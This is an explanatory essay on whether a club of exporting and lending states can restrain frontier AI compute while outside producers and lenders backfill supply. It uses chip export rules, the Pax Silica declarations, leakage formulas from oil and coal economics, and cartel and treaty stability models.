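# Whether a group of exporters and lenders can restrain frontier AI compute while outsiders keep supplying it

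## The exporters, the lenders and the suppliers outside

Frontier AI compute is the specialised hardware on which companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies in a handful of states make nearly all of it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has persuaded a few allies to hold back some of the machines that make such chips. A restraint is an agreed or coordinated decision by several states not to export or finance something they could sell. A club, which diplomats call a plurilateral group, is the group of more than two states, but not all, that practises the restraint.

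A state outside the club may still be able to make, finance, re-export or rent out the good that the club withholds. Backfill is the supply from such states that replaces what the club withholds. The leakage rate is the share of the withheld quantity that backfill replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). How far a restraint on AI compute can hold depends largely on this rate, but also on whether members keep to their own rule while outsiders take their sales.

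No group of states has publicly agreed to cap AI compute, or public lending for it, for all buyers. The chip controls of the 2020s apply to particular countries. Evidence on how a wider cap would work has to come from analogies with the limits governments placed on export credits for coal power plants and with export-control groups going back to the Cold War. These analogies could mislead, since many more countries can build a coal plant than can make an advanced chip.

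### The hardware and the states that supply it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. In the United States, Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators, and AMD, Google and Amazon design others. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series. The American designers mostly own no chip factories, so they send their designs to companies that run fabrication plants, or "fabs". TSMC in Taiwan usually makes the leading products.

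Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and Micron of the United States makes most of the rest.

The fab in turn depends on lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print the smallest patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is their only maker (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026). ASML also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. American and Japanese companies supply much of the remaining equipment, for etching, coating and inspecting the wafers.

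No single government therefore controls the whole chain. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that produce memory chips and chipmaking equipment. How quickly a restraint takes effect also depends on the layer. Refusing to sell accelerators deprives the buyer of them immediately, while refusing to sell lithography machines does little to this year's supply but limits future backfill, because the buyer can later make fewer chips for itself or for sale to others.

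Companies anywhere can rent accelerators in a data centre over a network, an arrangement called remote access. No chip crosses a border when they do, so counting chips at customs gives an incomplete picture of who has compute.

The US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the peak number of operations a second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator of 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

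989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800 TPP.

Multiplying operations per second by bit length allows speeds at different numerical precisions to be compared. The H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the product is nearly the same for both.

TPP adds up across chips, so regulators can also set thresholds for whole data centres. A US rule of November 2026, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre giving companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. At 15,824 TPP each, that is about 758 H100s, close to the roughly 750 that TechCrunch reported and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated.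 TPP doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's later H200 has more and faster HBM than the H100 and does more useful work on many tasks, yet its TPP is the same.

### Two instruments and two aims

Export licensing makes a sale unlawful without permission. An American exporter checks whether the chip is in a controlled category, where it is going, and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, and BIS approves the sale, attaches conditions or refuses. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the requirement covered advanced chips going to about 40 countries. It also covered companies headquartered in China or another embargoed state, wherever they took delivery. Under its "foreign direct product"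 rules, the United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, if their production depends on American technology.

In officially supported export credit, a government agency lends to a foreign buyer, guarantees a bank's loan to it, or insures the exporter or its bank against default, so that the buyer can pay for the country's goods over several years on better terms than it could get alone. The OECD Arrangement, which sets common terms for this credit, is a model for governments that want to limit it. But withholding credit does not prohibit a sale, which can still go ahead if the buyer finds the money elsewhere. A lending restraint should therefore most affect buyers with poor access to capital and have very little effect on the Gulf states. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes their part in the AI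 supply chain as energy and "abundant sovereign capital".

The two instruments can apply to the same transaction, so a bank that exports no chips may still have to ask who a data centre's tenants are. The law firm Katten advises companies that finance data centres abroad that the November rule may affect their customer relationships, because the licence depends on who will use the machines (*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

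A government may use either instrument to deny compute to a rival or to limit compute for everyone, and it can achieve the first without achieving the second. If Nvidia is barred from selling 10,000 accelerators to a Chinese buyer, it can sell them in Texas or Norway instead, and it will when orders exceed output. That leaves the rival with less compute but doesn't reduce the world's total.

American chip controls aim to deny chips to certain countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, came closest to a general limit. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and placed per-country limits on some of the largest data-centre authorisations. Eighteen countries were in Tier 1, the most favoured class. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates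 (UAE) were in Tier 2, and the Atlantic Council reports that they objected to staying at least a generation behind the frontier. Even this rule did not cap the world total, because it did not limit what Americans could install at home. It was also the policy of only one government, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The coordination that exists

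Governments coordinate on chips mainly by bringing their national laws roughly into line, usually at American urging. Japan and the Netherlands, for instance, each require a license under their own law to export certain chipmaking tools. CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents* gives the Dutch rules in English.

Governments adopted national controls partly because the older multilateral export-control regimes decide by consensus. A Dutch government document in the official publications series, Officiële Bekendmakingen, describes how a veto can stall a change even when all 27 EU member states favour it. It also reports the European Commission's view that this deadlock helped lead the Netherlands, Spain and Lithuania to adopt national controls. Such controls also fit the position Dutch ministers gave in an answer to the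 Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that each country is responsible for its own legislation. The ministers opposed laws that reach into other countries. The drawback of national controls is that any member can also loosen its rule alone.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, looks more like a formal club. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as signatories of the founding declaration, signed in Washington on 12 December 2025. By August 2026 the initiative had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the think tank ITIF. The Netherlands signed in June 2026, and so did the European Commission on behalf of the EU, according to the Commission's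 *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

Some observers have called Pax Silica a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) instead describes it as the front end of an effort to promote American technology. The texts mostly support the second reading. In the December declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed in full, the signatories affirm, recognise, believe and encourage many things. They come closest to a restraint when they "understand the importance of coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies from countries of concern. The word "respective" leaves each signatory with the policy it already has. They also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which is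 an undertaking to supply it.

The second text, a separate statement on AI opportunity, goes further in that direction. Governments of 35 countries and regions signed it at a summit in Washington in June 2026, by the count of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the version the ministry published, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories say they intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute" and to explore joint exports of their AI products. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

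Security became the focus again on 15 November 2026, when ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), concerns the supply chains of "super intelligence", which according to a footnote means artificial intelligence for some of the signatories. Most of it defines two things to protect. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, knowledge and means of production whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a serious advantage, or whose unauthorised transfer or misuse would pose significant risks. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy, communications and digital platforms. The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. Each state's own law determines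 which transfers need authorisation, so the definition adds no new limit on what a member may sell.

None of the three texts contains the phrase "export control". None sets a quantity, a penalty for defection (a member's breach of the restraint, exit from it, or use of exceptions that leave it without effect), or a scheduled review (a fixed date on which members must tighten, loosen, renew or end a restraint). The closest thing to a timetable is a schedule for projects. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the five proposed working groups could deliver over the next six months. The UAE has also proposed a verification platform that would show where advanced American chips are and who controls them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax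 Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

The money attached to Pax Silica also goes to building things. IO+ mentions a US fund of 250 million dollars for infrastructure and critical minerals. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) lists SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE among the prospective investors. None of the three declarations calls for a member's export-credit agency to refuse to finance a data centre.

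The ten countries that signed in November did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which hold two of the tightest chokepoints in the supply chain. The Netherlands, which has a monopoly on EUV machines, may have signed soon afterwards. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* relayed a *Financial Times* report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

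The binding rules come from American law, which applies to signatories as well as outsiders. On 16 November, a day after the San Francisco signing, BIS released its rule on remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule imposes new licence requirements, with exceptions, on advanced chips going to Singapore and the UAE, and bars chip designers headquartered in Israel from one of the two approved categories, although all three governments had just signed. The Vanguard USA adds that if other countries tolerate evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports or place offenders on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need special licences. Members of Congress have also proposed the Match Act, which would create ways to press partner countries into following US controls. The Dutch trade minister objected to the proposal, calling "cooperation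 by force" undesirable, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

For judging restraint, the working club is the United States and the governments whose licensing follows its lead. Signing a Pax Silica text is weak evidence that a government belongs to it. Outside the club, China makes its own accelerators. Other states make none but can pass chips on or host them for foreign tenants, and some governments and funds can pay for data centres that a club's lenders refuse to finance. The boundary is blurred. Singapore, for example, has signed the Pax Silica declarations, but the US rule lists it among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", the movement of lawfully exported chips to buyers or countries not allowed to have them.

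### Three tests of survival

A restraint can survive in three senses, and a government that claims success may have only one of them in mind.

1. **The members stay.** No state leaves the club, breaks the rule or hollows it out with exceptions. This test means something only where membership costs a state sales. Pax Silica's growth from seven signatories to 25 says little about restraint, because signing required nobody to give up a customer.
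2. **The rule outlasts its reviews.** The members reconsider the restraint, on a fixed date or after a change of government, and keep it in force. The AI Diffusion Rule failed here before any exporter had to comply.
3. **Less compute reaches the target than would have without the restraint.** For denial the target is a particular country. For a general limit it is the world as a whole, and sales that members redirect to other buyers count against the club.

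Suppose a club of five exporting states stops selling accelerators to a country that would otherwise have bought 100,000 H100s a year from them, or about 1.58 billion TPP. The members review and renew the rule after two years and again after four, and none of them leaves. Meanwhile, a state outside the club builds new fabs and sells the target 200,000 chips a year, each half as powerful as an H100, that it would not have sold if the club had kept trading. Those chips also total about 1.58 billion TPP. The club has passed the first two tests but failed the third, because the target has as much computing power as it would have had without the rule, and the members have lost the sales.

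The leakage rate in this case is 1. In general:

leakage rate = (outsiders' sales with the restraint − outsiders' sales without it) ÷ quantity withheld,

with every term in TPP. If the outsider had managed only 50,000 extra chips, the rate would have been 0.25, and the target would have gone without three quarters of the withheld compute. The subtraction matters. Chips that the outsider would have sold in any case are not backfill, and an analyst who counts them will think the restraint weaker than it is. Nobody can observe the sales that would have happened without the restraint, so every estimate of leakage rests on a model or a comparison.

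A club can also fail the first two tests after achieving much of what its members wanted. If the five exporters stopped cooperating in the fourth year, before the outsider's fabs had opened, the target would still have spent three years short of compute. That might be enough for a government that only wanted to delay a rival.

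## Economic models of how much outsiders replace

Economists estimate leakage from how buyers and sellers respond to price. When a club withholds part of the supply of a good, the price rises, which gives outsiders a reason to produce more and some buyers a reason to buy less. If outsiders respond strongly and buyers hardly at all, backfill replaces most of what the club withheld. Most of this work concerns fossil fuels, because climate economists want to know whether a country that leaves its oil or coal in the ground reduces how much the world burns or only shifts sales to other producers.

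### The formula

Economists measure these responses as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price. The leakage rate depends on three numbers:

- *s*, the outsiders' share of total supply;
- *h*, the elasticity of the outsiders' supply;
- *e*, the elasticity of demand, written here as a positive number.

Suppose buyers take Q units a year in all, and the club withdraws a small quantity q and keeps the rest of its output fixed. The price rises by some fraction x. Outsiders were selling s·Q units, so they add s·Q·h·x. Buyers reduce their purchases by Q·e·x. The market balances again when these two changes together equal the quantity withheld:

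q = s·Q·h·x + Q·e·x

The leakage rate L is the outsiders' part of that sum. Q and x cancel:

L = s·h / (e + s·h)

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives the general version for oil, in which leakage is the elasticity of world supply divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities (again taking demand as positive). The elasticity of world supply is the average across all producers, weighted by their shares. A club that holds its output fixed adds zero to that average, so the elasticity of world supply is s·h.

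Two cases with invented numbers show the range. A small outsider working close to capacity might have s = 0.1 and h = 0.5, and buyers might have e = 1, which describes people who spend a fixed budget whatever the price:

L = 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%.

A large outsider with room to expand might have s = 0.4 and h = 2, with the same buyers:

L = 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%.

If the club withheld 90,000 accelerators, the small outsider would add about 4,300 and the large one 40,000. The formula uses only the product of an outsider's share and elasticity, so an outsider with 10% of supply and an elasticity of 2 replaces 17% of the withheld quantity, as does one with 40% of supply and an elasticity of 0.5.

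Buyers' response to price matters just as much. If AI companies regard compute as essential and e is only 0.25, the large outsider replaces 76% instead of 44%. Leakage reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price or outsiders will supply any quantity without a price rise. Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible for oil, although people have defended drilling in the United States by claiming one-for-one replacement.

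### Capacity, time and weaker chips

A fab that already runs day and night cannot make more chips next month, even if the price rises. Its *h* is close to zero until someone installs more equipment. Oil has a similar limit. *What is the effect of EU's fuel-tax cuts on Russia's oil income?* (2022) caps the short-run elasticity of supply at 0.1, so even a 50% price rise would add only about 5 million barrels a day. This is the study's practical limit for one year, and reaching it would take maximum increases from producers everywhere, the return of sanctioned Iranian and Venezuelan oil to the market, and large withdrawals from storage.

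New plants raise *h* later, and once they open they raise *s* too. The two invented cases can therefore describe one outsider at two dates. Suppose the club withholds 90,000 accelerators a year for six years, and the outsider replaces 5% of them in each of the first three years and 44% in each of the last three. Over the six years, the outsider replaces about 133,000 of the 540,000 accelerators withheld, or roughly a quarter.

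Leakage may not be low even in the short run, because buyers also adjust slowly. If *h* and *e* both fall to a tenth of their long-run values, the formula gives the same rate as before. Leakage for chips starts low only if fab capacity limits outsiders' supply response more than reluctance to cut back limits buyers' response.

Prest and colleagues use long-run elasticities for oil, partly because traders can store a barrel and sell it in another year. Accelerators lose value faster. A chip that arrives three years late competes with newer designs, and the buyer has lost three years of use. Leakage in the early years therefore matters in itself for AI compute, and an analyst should not average it with leakage in later years.

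Weaker outside chips also replace less computing power. Suppose outsiders make 40% of all accelerators, but each has half the total processing performance (TPP) of a club chip. Their share of computing power is then 25%, and with h = 2 and e = 1 the leakage rate falls from 44% to 33%. Even 33% may be too high if the outside chips have slower memory or poorer software, because TPP doesn't account for those differences.

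Climate economists make the same kind of correction. According to Prest and colleagues, a barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse-gas emissions over its life, against 520 for an average barrel. With leakage of about 57%, average replacement oil emits nearly 300 kilograms, so leaving the Canadian barrel in the ground prevents about 350.

### Estimates from oil and coal

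Prest and colleagues gathered 21 estimates of the elasticity of oil demand, which average 0.33 in absolute value, and nine of oil supply, which average 0.42. These averages give leakage of 56%. They also drew 10,000 random pairs from the two lists and got a mean leakage of 57%. The individual estimates vary so much that leakage ranges from 32%, with the least elastic supply (0.25) and the most elastic demand (0.53), to 82%, with the most elastic supply (0.55) and the least elastic demand (0.12). All these figures apply to a barrel withheld from a market in which nearly all other producers remain free to pump more.

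*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) models a cut in oil production by Norway, which produced about 2% of the world's oil. It sets the long-run elasticities of oil demand and of supply outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, both at 0.5. In the main case, OPEC chooses its output to maximise its income, and other producers replace 55% of the oil Norway withholds. If OPEC behaves like an ordinary competitor, they replace 51%. Some users also switch from more expensive oil to coal and gas, which undoes about another 9% of the emissions saving. Buyers of AI compute could similarly switch to older processors or gaming cards, which a count of accelerators alone would miss.

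The results depend heavily on how the largest outsider behaves. Fæhn and colleagues report the net fall in world emissions for each unit of carbon that Norway leaves in the ground:

| Assumption about the oil market | Net fall in emissions |
|---|---|
| OPEC maximises its income | 0.353 |
| OPEC competes like other producers | 0.383 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.490 |
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | 0.005 |
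| Supply is twice as elastic as demand | 0.204 |
| Demand is twice as elastic as supply | 0.528 |

When OPEC keeps the price fixed, it replaces all the oil that Norway withholds, so Norway's cut achieves almost nothing. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a government that paid its manufacturers to meet any shortage at the old price. This would work only if the manufacturers had spare fabs, so capacity matters more for chips than the oil figures suggest.

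Widening a club of exporters leaves fewer producers outside it, which lowers *s* in the formula. Richter, Mendelevitch and Jotzo (2015) modelled export taxes on steam coal, which power stations burn. In their model, a tax by Australia alone had little effect on world emissions, while a joint tax by a coalition of major exporters cut them by up to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

*Closing Coal* (Collier and Venables, 2014) gives an example in which a club of producers with half the world's coal halves the amount it offers at any given price. It assumes that the elasticity of supply is one and that buyers can switch fairly easily to another fuel. The price rises by 10% and coal use falls by 18%. Mines outside the club dig 10% more, which works out to a leakage rate of a little over a fifth. A demand cut of the same size by half the world's consumers lowers coal use by only 9%,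 because coal becomes cheaper and consumers elsewhere burn more.

That comparison favours restraint by suppliers because Collier and Venables assume that demand for coal responds more to price than supply does. This is a reasonable assumption, since power companies can replace coal with gas or renewables. Companies that train frontier models have poorer substitutes for accelerators. The coal example is therefore weak evidence that leakage would be low for chips, where low leakage would have to come mainly from limits on outside supply.

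Oil economists can also estimate elasticities from decades of data on prices and quantities. There appears to be no comparable record for AI accelerators, whose market is young and whose designs change every year or two. Sellers of scarce accelerators ration them partly by choosing which orders to fill, so economists cannot tell from the listed price how much less buyers would purchase if it rose. The formula also assumes a small cut in the world's supply. If a club withdrew most of it, buyers and outsiders would face conditions far from those in which anyone has measured their behaviour.

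Governments also build fabs for reasons unrelated to current prices, such as self-sufficiency. The output of such a plant counts as leakage only if the government built it because of the restraint, a decision that price elasticities would not have predicted. The models can't be used to identify those plants, so an analyst has to look for evidence of what the government planned before the restraint.

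Results about timing apply even less well to chips. Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, show that a credible announcement of future supply cuts delays emissions abroad. They assume a resource that runs out, so an outside producer who expects higher prices later can gain by leaving more in the ground now. A chipmaker has no such stock to save, so advance notice of a chip restraint would more likely lead outsiders to start building early and buyers to stock up.

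### Controlling what outsiders need

A club may be able to reduce *h* itself. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, models a climate coalition that can buy fossil-fuel deposits in countries that have not joined. In the model, only the coalition cares about emissions. It buys the deposits that cost the most to exploit and leaves them unexploited. Their owners sell cheaply because they would have made little profit from them.

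After the sale, the outsiders still work their cheap deposits, but they have no others that a slightly higher price would make worth digging. Their supply has become "locally inelastic", with *h* equal to zero for small price changes. The coalition can then cut its own output a little without the outsiders increasing theirs.

Control over chipmaking tools and memory could work in a similar way. If an outsider can get only enough high-bandwidth memory for 100,000 accelerators a year, it will still finish only 100,000 even if their price doubles. If such controls lowered *h* from 2 to 0.5 for the large outsider in the earlier example, leakage would fall from 44% to 17%. The club would only have to prevent expansion, not shut existing fabs.

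An important weakness of the comparison is that Harstad's outsiders sell their deposits willingly, at a price they accept, while a state that cannot buy lithography machines gets no compensation and has a strong reason to develop its own. Harstad notes a milder form of this problem in his own scheme, where outsiders may search for new deposits or spend too much on making extraction cheaper, which weakens the result. Collier and Venables add that governments may refuse to let foreigners buy and close their mines.

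The same formula applies one step up the supply chain, to the machines that make chips. If firms outside the club make few of these machines and cannot soon make more, leakage in machines stays low, which keeps *h* low for chips. If those firms catch up, the controls become less effective at restraining both machines and chips. Machines that an outsider bought before the controls also keep producing chips for years.

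The formula cannot give a leakage rate above 100%, but actual leakage could exceed that if outsiders build new industries. Harstad cites Babiker's long-run model of climate policy, in which firms can enter and leave the market and leakage reaches as much as 130%. That figure doesn't carry over to chips, because the model concerns emissions from industry rather than withheld supply, but it suggests that a model with a fixed set of producers can miss the effect of new entrants. An outsider that has paid for its first advanced fabs and learned to run them may sell more than the club ever withheld. Determining whether China is doing so would require data on its actual output.

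### New chips and redirected chips

The formula concerns the total supply of a good. When a club wants only to deny chips to one country, outsiders can supply that country without making more chips.

Suppose the target would have bought 100,000 accelerators a year from the club, and an outside producer sells 60,000 equally good ones a year to customers in other countries. When the club stops selling to the target, the outsider sends its 60,000 to the target instead, and its old customers buy from the club. The target has then replaced 60% of what it lost. World output stays the same, provided the club finds buyers for the other 40,000.

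If the club instead wants a general limit and makes 100,000 fewer accelerators, the outsider may still redirect its 60,000 to the target, but its old customers go without. Worldwide leakage is zero as long as the outsider makes no more chips than before. An analyst who saw only the shipments to the target would report 60% leakage in both cases.

The coal trade shows how quickly such a switch can happen. According to the University of Queensland's *What lessons can Australia learn from China’s coal import bans?*, Australian coal exports to China effectively fell to zero after China restricted them in late 2020. China burned no less coal and bought more from other countries, including Indonesia. But China had imposed the ban itself and could still choose among willing sellers. A country targeted by an exporters' club has fewer sellers to choose from. If the only capable outside producer is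 the target's own industry, redirection may only mean keeping at home what that industry would have exported.

### Loans instead of chips

The formula also applies to lending. If a club's export-credit agencies stop financing data centres, *s* is the share of such finance that comes from lenders outside the restraint, *h* is how readily those lenders lend more when the return rises, and *e* is how much borrowers cut their plans when credit becomes more expensive. If the restraint covers only official credit, commercial banks in the member states count as outsiders.

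Outside loans are a closer substitute for the club's loans than outside chips are for the club's chips. A dollar from a Gulf fund buys the same accelerator as a dollar from an American agency, and a lender with cash can expand without building a plant. If *h* is 10, an invented value chosen to reflect this, and *e* is 1, outside lenders with only 10% of the market replace half of the withheld loans, and those with 40% replace 80%. Outside lenders may still want a higher interest rate or quicker repayment, and some borrowers may be too risky for them. But a club of lenders has no equivalent of the lithography machine to hold *h* down.

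A limit on lending can still support a limit on exports. Fæhn and colleagues show that if a country cuts its production and consumption of a fuel by the same amount, the world price does not change, and outsiders have no new reason to produce. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) likewise argues that combining supply and demand policies can reduce leakage. For AI compute, exporters would withhold 100,000 accelerators while lenders declined to finance data centres that would have bought the same number.

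This works only to the extent that the data centres stay unbuilt. If outside lenders finance 80% of them, demand falls by 20,000 accelerators instead of 100,000, and the market is still 80,000 short. The large outsider replaces 44% of the shortfall, so it supplies about 36,000 extra accelerators, compared with about 44,000 if the lenders had done nothing.

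## Models of why members stay or leave, and what reviews change

Backfill by outsiders makes a restraint less effective and gives members less reason to keep to it. A government that expects outsiders to make the sale anyway gives up income and gets little in return. No court can force a government to stay in the group, so economists ask whether staying is in each member's own interest.

### The stability test

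The usual test comes from the study of cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The others sell as much as they like at that price. A cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving, after allowing for how the smaller cartel would change the price.
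- No outsider gains by joining, after allowing for how the larger cartel would change the price.

Outsiders always earn more than members in this model, because they get the higher price without cutting output. Members may still stay, because the price falls when one leaves, and the leaver can lose more from the lower price than it gains from extra sales. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of firms always has at least one stable cartel size. If there are infinitely many, infinitely small firms, no cartel is stable, because one departure doesn't change the price.

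The stable cartel may be small. In their numerical example it has exactly three members, however many more firms the industry contains. With ten firms and no cartel, each firm earns a profit of 125.0 (in thousandths). If three firms form a cartel, each member earns 127.9 and each outsider 130.8. A member that left would earn 127.5 and an outsider that joined would earn 130.2, so no firm gains by switching. This cartel raises the price by only about 2%. A cartel of all ten would raise each firm's profit by a third, but it would be unstable.

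Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied similar reasoning to governments and concluded that voluntary agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource. He worked through an example in a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (1995). Ten identical countries each pay for their own pollution cuts, and all ten benefit from the total. The members of an agreement choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while outsiders choose what is best for themselves:

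| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members. The three achieve about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

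The three stay together because if one left, the other two would each reduce their cuts from 120 units to 80. The leaver would lose as much from those smaller cuts as it saved by leaving. Barrett considers the threat credible because the remaining two would be acting in their own interest. In a large group, the reaction to one departure is too small to deter anyone.

A chip club has the advantage that few countries can supply the hardware. Barrett's final chapter, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, concludes that agreements among a few countries can bring large gains, though success is not assured. But the prospect of other members relaxing their controls may not deter a country from leaving. If the United States would keep refusing to sell accelerators to China whatever the Netherlands did about lithography machines, the Dutch would have to weigh their lost sales against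 the security they gained from their own refusal.

### When a member would rather sell

That choice can be put in numbers. Suppose a member values each accelerator kept from the target at 3 and would earn 2 by selling it. It expects a leakage rate of *r*. It prefers to keep the restraint if

3(1 − r) ≥ 2,

so *r* may not exceed one third. If *r* is 0.6, withholding the chip is worth only 1.2 to the member, and it needs a penalty for selling or a payment for not selling of at least 0.8 a chip. At *r* = 0.8 it needs 1.4.

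The limit depends on how much a member values denying chips to the target. A government that values denial at 10 will tolerate backfill of up to 80%, while one that values it at 2 will sell if it expects any backfill. Members of a club seldom have the same limit, and a member that leaves adds to the backfill facing those who stay. Suppose a club has three members with limits of 20%, 50% and 75%, and outsiders replace 30% of what they withhold. The member with the lowest limit leaves and starts selling. If its sales raise *r* to 55% for the other two, the second member also leaves, and if that raises *r* to 80%, so does the third. The restraint then collapses, even though outsiders initially replaced only 30% of the withheld chips.

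A member may want to sell even when no outsider would replace the withheld chips, because refusing a sale benefits every member that fears the target, while only the refusing state loses the revenue. Suppose five members each value a withheld chip at 1 and the seller would earn 2. Withholding the chip is worth 5 to the club but only 1 to the seller, so a member acting alone would sell. If outsiders replace a share r of the withheld chips, the club as a whole does not lose from restraint as long as 5(1 − r) is at least 2, which means leakage of up to 60%. Penalties, payments and treaty clauses can get each member to act in the club's joint interest, but they cannot make restraint worthwhile when leakage is too high for the club to benefit.

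### Trade penalties

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested penalties with a model of 15 regions. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no region joins. If the carbon price is 25 dollars a ton and all other high-income countries are members, joining without a tariff would cost the United States a net 8.2 billion dollars a year. With a 4% tariff, it would gain 44.1 billion by joining, because it would avoid the other members' tariffs and collect its own on imports from outsiders.

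Nordhaus relies on the fact that a small tariff usually benefits the country that imposes it, so members are willing to carry out a threat to impose one. Most sanctions, including a refusal to sell chips, hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target. A chip club would therefore have to use some other trade to punish defectors in a way that benefits its own members. The proposed Match Act would instead set partner governments a deadline for aligning their controls.

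Tariffs look weaker against a non-member that makes its own chips. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but a large economy that supplies the members with other goods might well do so. His penalties also failed when the club asked for too much. In his model, most regions facing a carbon price of 100 dollars preferred to pay the tariff unless it was very high, and with few members left, the tariff hurt outsiders less. A government that regards its chip industry as essential to its security would probably also choose the tariff over joining. Tariffs should work better on a state that only re-exports or hosts chips, because it has less to gain from backfill and may depend heavily on the members' markets.

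A club can also penalize outsiders by restricting trade in the restrained good itself. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars its parties from trading in those chemicals with non-parties. Barrett explains that this stops outsiders from supplying members and gives outsiders a reason to join. But he doubts that the treaty changed much. A 1988 US government study estimated that acting alone would bring the United States $1,373 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, so it had ample reason to act without a treaty. Few chip exporters would have as strong a reason to give up sales on their own.

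### Payments and termination clauses

Side payments can keep a member in the group when it would otherwise sell. Under the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, Canada and Japan gave up hunting seals at sea, and Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, compensated them with part of the catch on land. A later version of the treaty set this share at 15% of the annual harvest. The arrangement worked partly because only four countries were involved, so there was no fifth to take over the hunting at sea when Canada and Japan stopped.

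For chips, outside supply raises the payment a member needs to forgo a sale and lowers what the other members will pay. The member in the earlier example values denial at 3 and would earn 2 from a sale. If a partner values denial at 5, then at *r* = 0.6 the member needs 0.8 and the partner gets 2 from each withheld chip, so they can strike a deal. At *r* = 0.9 the member needs 1.7 and the partner gets only 0.5, so they can't. A deal is possible only up to a leakage of *r* = 0.75, where the member needs 1.25 and the partner also gets 1.25.

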